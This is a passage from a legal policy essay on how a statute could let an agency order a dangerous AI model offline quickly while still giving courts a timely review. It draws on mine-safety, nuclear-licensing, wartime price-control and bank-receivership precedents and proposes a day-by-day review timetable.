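The Mine Act also has a slower procedure for conditions that are not yet an imminent danger but that existing technology cannot fix. The inspector gives notice, officials investigate, and anyone interested can ask for a public hearing before the Secretary of Labor closes the area. An AI law could include a similar procedure for flaws that are not yet an emergency.

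### One court for every challenge

The Hobbs Act gives federal appeals courts exclusive jurisdiction over challenges to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) licensing orders. In July 2025 the NRC granted an exemption that Holtec needed to restart Palisades, a closed nuclear plant in Michigan. Beyond Nuclear and other groups sued in a federal trial court that November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Regulator Argues Court Can’t Review Palisades Challenge* (2026).

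The judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because the groups had sued in the wrong court (Justice Department, *Court Dismisses Case Challenging Exemptions for Company to Restart Nuclear Power Plant*, 2026). The 60-day deadline for suing in the right one had apparently passed by the time they filed. An activist told Michigan Public (2026) that the exemption was "a series of backflips" by the NRC, but the judge had no power to rule on that criticism.

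The act also limits who may sue. Texas challenged a license for a nuclear waste storage site and lost because it had not been a party to the licensing decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Tosses Texas Nuclear Storage Suit per High Court* (2025). A similar AI law would bar hospitals and other customers from suing unless the agency let them take part in its hearing.

If a statute sends every challenge to one court, that court can still suspend the shutdown order. A single court does prevent parallel cases, and would have spared Anthropic from fighting its exclusion by the Pentagon in courts in San Francisco and Washington at the same time.

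An owner who disobeys may also get a second chance to attack the order. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges in enforcement cases may decide for themselves whether an agency has read its statute correctly, despite the Hobbs Act. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That District Courts Are Not Bound By Agency Interpretations* (2025) quotes the holding. Under a law worded like the Hobbs Act, a developer that kept its model online could argue in the penalty case that the agency had misread its powers. Congress could prevent this by adding a clause that forbids other courts to consider whether an order is valid. The Federalist Society points out in a summary of the case that Congress used such a clause in 1942 but left it out of the Hobbs Act.

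### No suspension while the case is pending

The 1942 clause was part of the law that let a federal administrator cap prices during the Second World War. A seller who objected had to protest to the administrator first and could then go to the Emergency Court of Appeals, a temporary court whose judges the Chief Justice picked from other federal courts (Federal Judicial Center's *Price Control Regulations*). That court could cancel a price cap but could not suspend it while reviewing the case. Even if the seller won, the ruling took effect only after at least 30 days, or longer if someone asked the Supreme Court to review it.

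Albert Yakus and other meat wholesalers in Massachusetts sold beef above the cap without filing a protest. At their criminal trials, they offered to prove that no wholesaler could obey the cap without losing money. The judge refused to hear the evidence because only the Emergency Court could consider it. By then, the time for protests had passed. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions.

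Chief Justice Harlan Stone reasoned that judges had always been free to refuse an injunction that might harm the public in a way no bond could repair, and that Congress could make that choice for them in advance. He thought the damage from delayed or uneven price controls would be "beyond repair". The wholesalers could also limit their losses. The administrator could suspend his cap if a seller showed that it was causing hardship, and the law did not require anyone to sell beef, so nobody had to sell it at a loss.

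This reasoning supports keeping an AI shutdown order in force while a court reviews it. Stone considered it tolerable for a wholesaler to stop selling while a court reviewed the cap, and a shutdown order requires much the same of a developer. But he relied on the "special circumstances" of a war, and the caps covered a whole industry, so an order against one company in peacetime would be harder to defend.

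The Court also did not decide whether the government could convict a seller who was still diligently challenging a price cap through the proper channel. Justice Wiley Rutledge, dissenting, thought any court that helped enforce the law should be able to consider whether the law was constitutional, according to EBSCO's *Yakus v. United States*.

### Why courts cannot restrain a bank's receiver

When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) usually becomes its receiver, taking over the bank, selling its assets and paying its creditors. Section 1821(j) bars courts from any action that would "restrain or affect" this work, unless the FDIC's board requests it. According to a passage quoted in *Mile High Banks v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*, the purpose is to let the FDIC act "promptly and effectively without judicial interference".

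In August 2009, Bank of America asked the collapsing Colonial Bank to return thousands of mortgage loans and the money from their sale, together worth more than $1 billion. A judge ordered Colonial not to touch them. The FDIC became Colonial's receiver the next day, and in September the judge extended the ban to the FDIC, reasoning that the loans had never belonged to Colonial. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the injunction in *Bank of America National Association v. Colonial Bank* (2010), holding that section 1821(j) protects the FDIC even when it breaks its own procedures, as long as it is doing a receiver's work.

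Bank of America could still file a claim with the FDIC and, if the FDIC refused it, ask a federal judge to decide it from scratch. A bank's owners can separately contest the takeover, but owners of a national bank must sue within 30 days.

This bar suits banks because most of the losses are financial and can be repaid. It works less well when money cannot replace what is lost. In 1993, for example, the D.C. Circuit relied on it to reject the National Trust for Historic Preservation's attempt to stop the FDIC from selling a building. An AI developer would be worse off than Bank of America, since it usually could not recover its lost sales from the government afterward.

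Even with this bar, the trial judge's injunction restrained the FDIC for more than seven months before the appeals court lifted it. Congress therefore needs to pair a ban on suspending AI orders with a fast appeal for the agency, in case a judge overlooks or misreads the ban.

### The limit on closing the courts

Congress has much less freedom to rule out review altogether. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a former CIA employee claimed that the agency had dismissed him for being gay. The law let the CIA's director dismiss employees "in his discretion". The Supreme Court held that this wording barred a challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act but not his constitutional claims, according to the O'Connor Archive's *Webster v. Doe*. Congress must be especially clear if it means to bar constitutional claims, because it is doubtful whether the Constitution lets it close every court to them.

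The government had warned that judges would be "rummaging around" in the CIA's affairs. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that judges already heard employment discrimination suits against the agency and could control what evidence each side obtained. Courts would probably give the same answer to an agency that relied on secret tests of an AI model.

*Webster* protects a developer's claims that the government punished its speech or denied it a hearing, but not a claim that officials misread its test results. Congress barred courts from hearing most claims of that kind about export controls like those on Fable. *Webster* also doesn't guarantee a quick decision. A law that stops courts from suspending a shutdown order for the first two weeks and then provides full review is therefore much safer legally than one that forbids review.

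Judges also tend to read unclear limits on their power narrowly. In *Sierra Club v. FDIC* (1993), the Fifth Circuit said it would reject the FDIC's reading of section 1821(j) unless Congress had "clearly and unambiguously" limited the courts (*Sierra Club Lone Star Chapter v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*). In 2011, the D.C. Circuit let a mining company seek temporary relief from an order that officials had issued after an explosion, although the review commission had said the Mine Act did not allow such relief. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Performance Coal Co. v. Federal Mine Safety & Review Commission* explains that the order came under a different section from imminent-danger orders. If Congress wants an AI shutdown order to hold during review, it should specify what each court may do and when.

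### An illustrative sequence for an AI order

The following hypothetical timetable combines an order that is binding immediately with deadlines for the government and the judge.

| Day | Step | Weakness it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agency gives the developer signed findings and its unclassified evidence, and the order takes effect | The Commerce Department did not explain its order against Fable; Michigan never got a court to enforce its notice to Enbridge |
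| 3 | An official who did not issue the order hears the developer and can narrow or cancel it | Hesse did not properly hear RWE; the Pentagon official who assessed Anthropic was also negotiating with it |
| 5 | The agency files its evidence in the one court that may review the order | Anthropic had to sue the Pentagon in two courts |
| 14 | A judge rules on the order, which no court may suspend before then; it expires unless the judge confirms it | The first Campbell order expired in August 2025, but the court did not rule on it until September 2026 |
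| 60 | A confirmed order expires unless the judge renews it on current evidence | The Secretary of Energy kept renewing the Campbell order without a court's approval |

The findings matter most, because they establish the government's reasons before a lawsuit begins. They should state what harm the agency fears, how likely it is and how soon it could happen. They should also explain why a filter or limiting access to vetted customers would not be enough. The department lost the Campbell case partly because it had not said how severe or likely a power shortage was.

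Two weeks is a tight schedule for a judge. Judge Rita Lin took 17 days to grant Anthropic's injunction against the Pentagon, and the D.C. Circuit took 30 days to refuse a stay. The agency would save some time by filing its evidence on day 5 without waiting for the developer to sue. If this timetable had applied to Fable, a judge would have had to rule by June 26, five days before the model came back. The government would have had to defend its reasons in court, which it never did.

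Congress cannot easily make a judge meet a deadline, but it can decide what happens if the judge misses it. In *Miller v. French* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld a law that automatically suspended certain court orders on prison conditions if a judge did not rule in time on a request to end them. Under the timetable, the shutdown order lapses if the judge misses the deadline. Anthropic's policy framework (2026) suggests a similar rule, under which emergency measures would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

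That rule protects the developer, but a dangerous model could go back online because a judge was too busy to act. Under the Mine Act, by contrast, an order stays in force until someone cancels it. A reasonable compromise would let the judge extend an AI order once, for a week, after finding that the agency has presented serious evidence. If the judge cancels the order, delaying the cancellation by two or three days would give the agency time to ask an appeals court to restore the order.

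Officials could still avoid a ruling by withdrawing an order on day 13 and issuing it again a week later. Congress could forbid a second order on the same evidence without a judge's approval. It could also let developers claim part of their losses from an unlawful order. Legion LegalTech's case over Fable ended without a ruling partly because the company had no such claim, which would have left the court something to decide. The prospect of paying might make officials more careful, but it could also make them hesitate when they should act.

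### Speed against the risk of abuse

Fast orders are most valuable when the danger is real and the harm would be irreversible. A Senate report on coal mine safety warned in 1969 that delays "of a few minutes" could be disastrous. The developer in the earlier example, which loses $200 million a month while its model is offline, would lose about $93 million in two weeks. If the model could cause $100 billion of harm, the order is worth that cost when the chance of the harm during those two weeks is above about 0.09 percent, or one in 1,070. This calculation leaves out customers' losses, which could easily exceed the developer's.

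The calculation also assumes that officials are honestly trying to prevent the harm. A cabinet secretary with a grudge could use the same power to take a rival's or critic's main product offline for two weeks, and no judge could stop it sooner. The company might lose customers for good, and some other developers would probably avoid criticizing the government. A ruling on day 14 would end the shutdown without undoing much of that damage.

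The order against Fable made these fears concrete. Its speed caused widespread concern, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that officials can now suspend a company's flagship product under criteria "the public has never seen". A Cato Institute commentary argues that people should be able to know the rules in advance and adjust to them, and that officials should act only where they clearly have authority and treat like cases alike. It argues that if Fable's abilities justified an order, other developers with similar models should have received letters too.

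Many critics of the order still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a power to block models that outside testing shows to be unacceptably risky. He would limit this power to the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers, and he wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should write a law with "meaningful standards and a defined process". According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), such a law would have to answer questions including who decides, what evidence is enough, and how the public will know a decision was justified.

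Anthropic's framework lists several ways to restrain the agency. One is to make it sue for any remedy, except in an emergency. Another is to let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an outside evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. This second limit would make a political order much harder to disguise. But it could leave the agency unable to act if its own staff found a danger that the evaluator had missed, and the developer would normally choose the evaluator. In an emergency, it seems safer to let the agency act on its own tests and have a judge examine them within two weeks.

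Some in the industry also distrust Amodei's proposals because they think the rules would protect Anthropic from competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that a large company can afford complicated compliance rules while a start-up with ten employees cannot. The framework partly addresses this by covering only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. However, this would exempt small firms from the emergency shutdown power as well, even if their models were just as dangerous. A law could apply only that power to small developers and spare them the routine reports.

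The framework would also have the agency hold all covered models of equal ability to the same standard. This is probably the best protection against favoritism, because a judge can check it by comparing test results. In an emergency, the agency could stop the model it had already tested and use the two weeks before the ruling to test its competitors. If those models were equally dangerous and the agency had no good reason for leaving them online, the judge would have grounds to suspect its motives. The judge could then keep the order in force for a few days and require the agency to act on the other models or explain why it had not. Canceling the order would still be wrong if the first model were dangerous.
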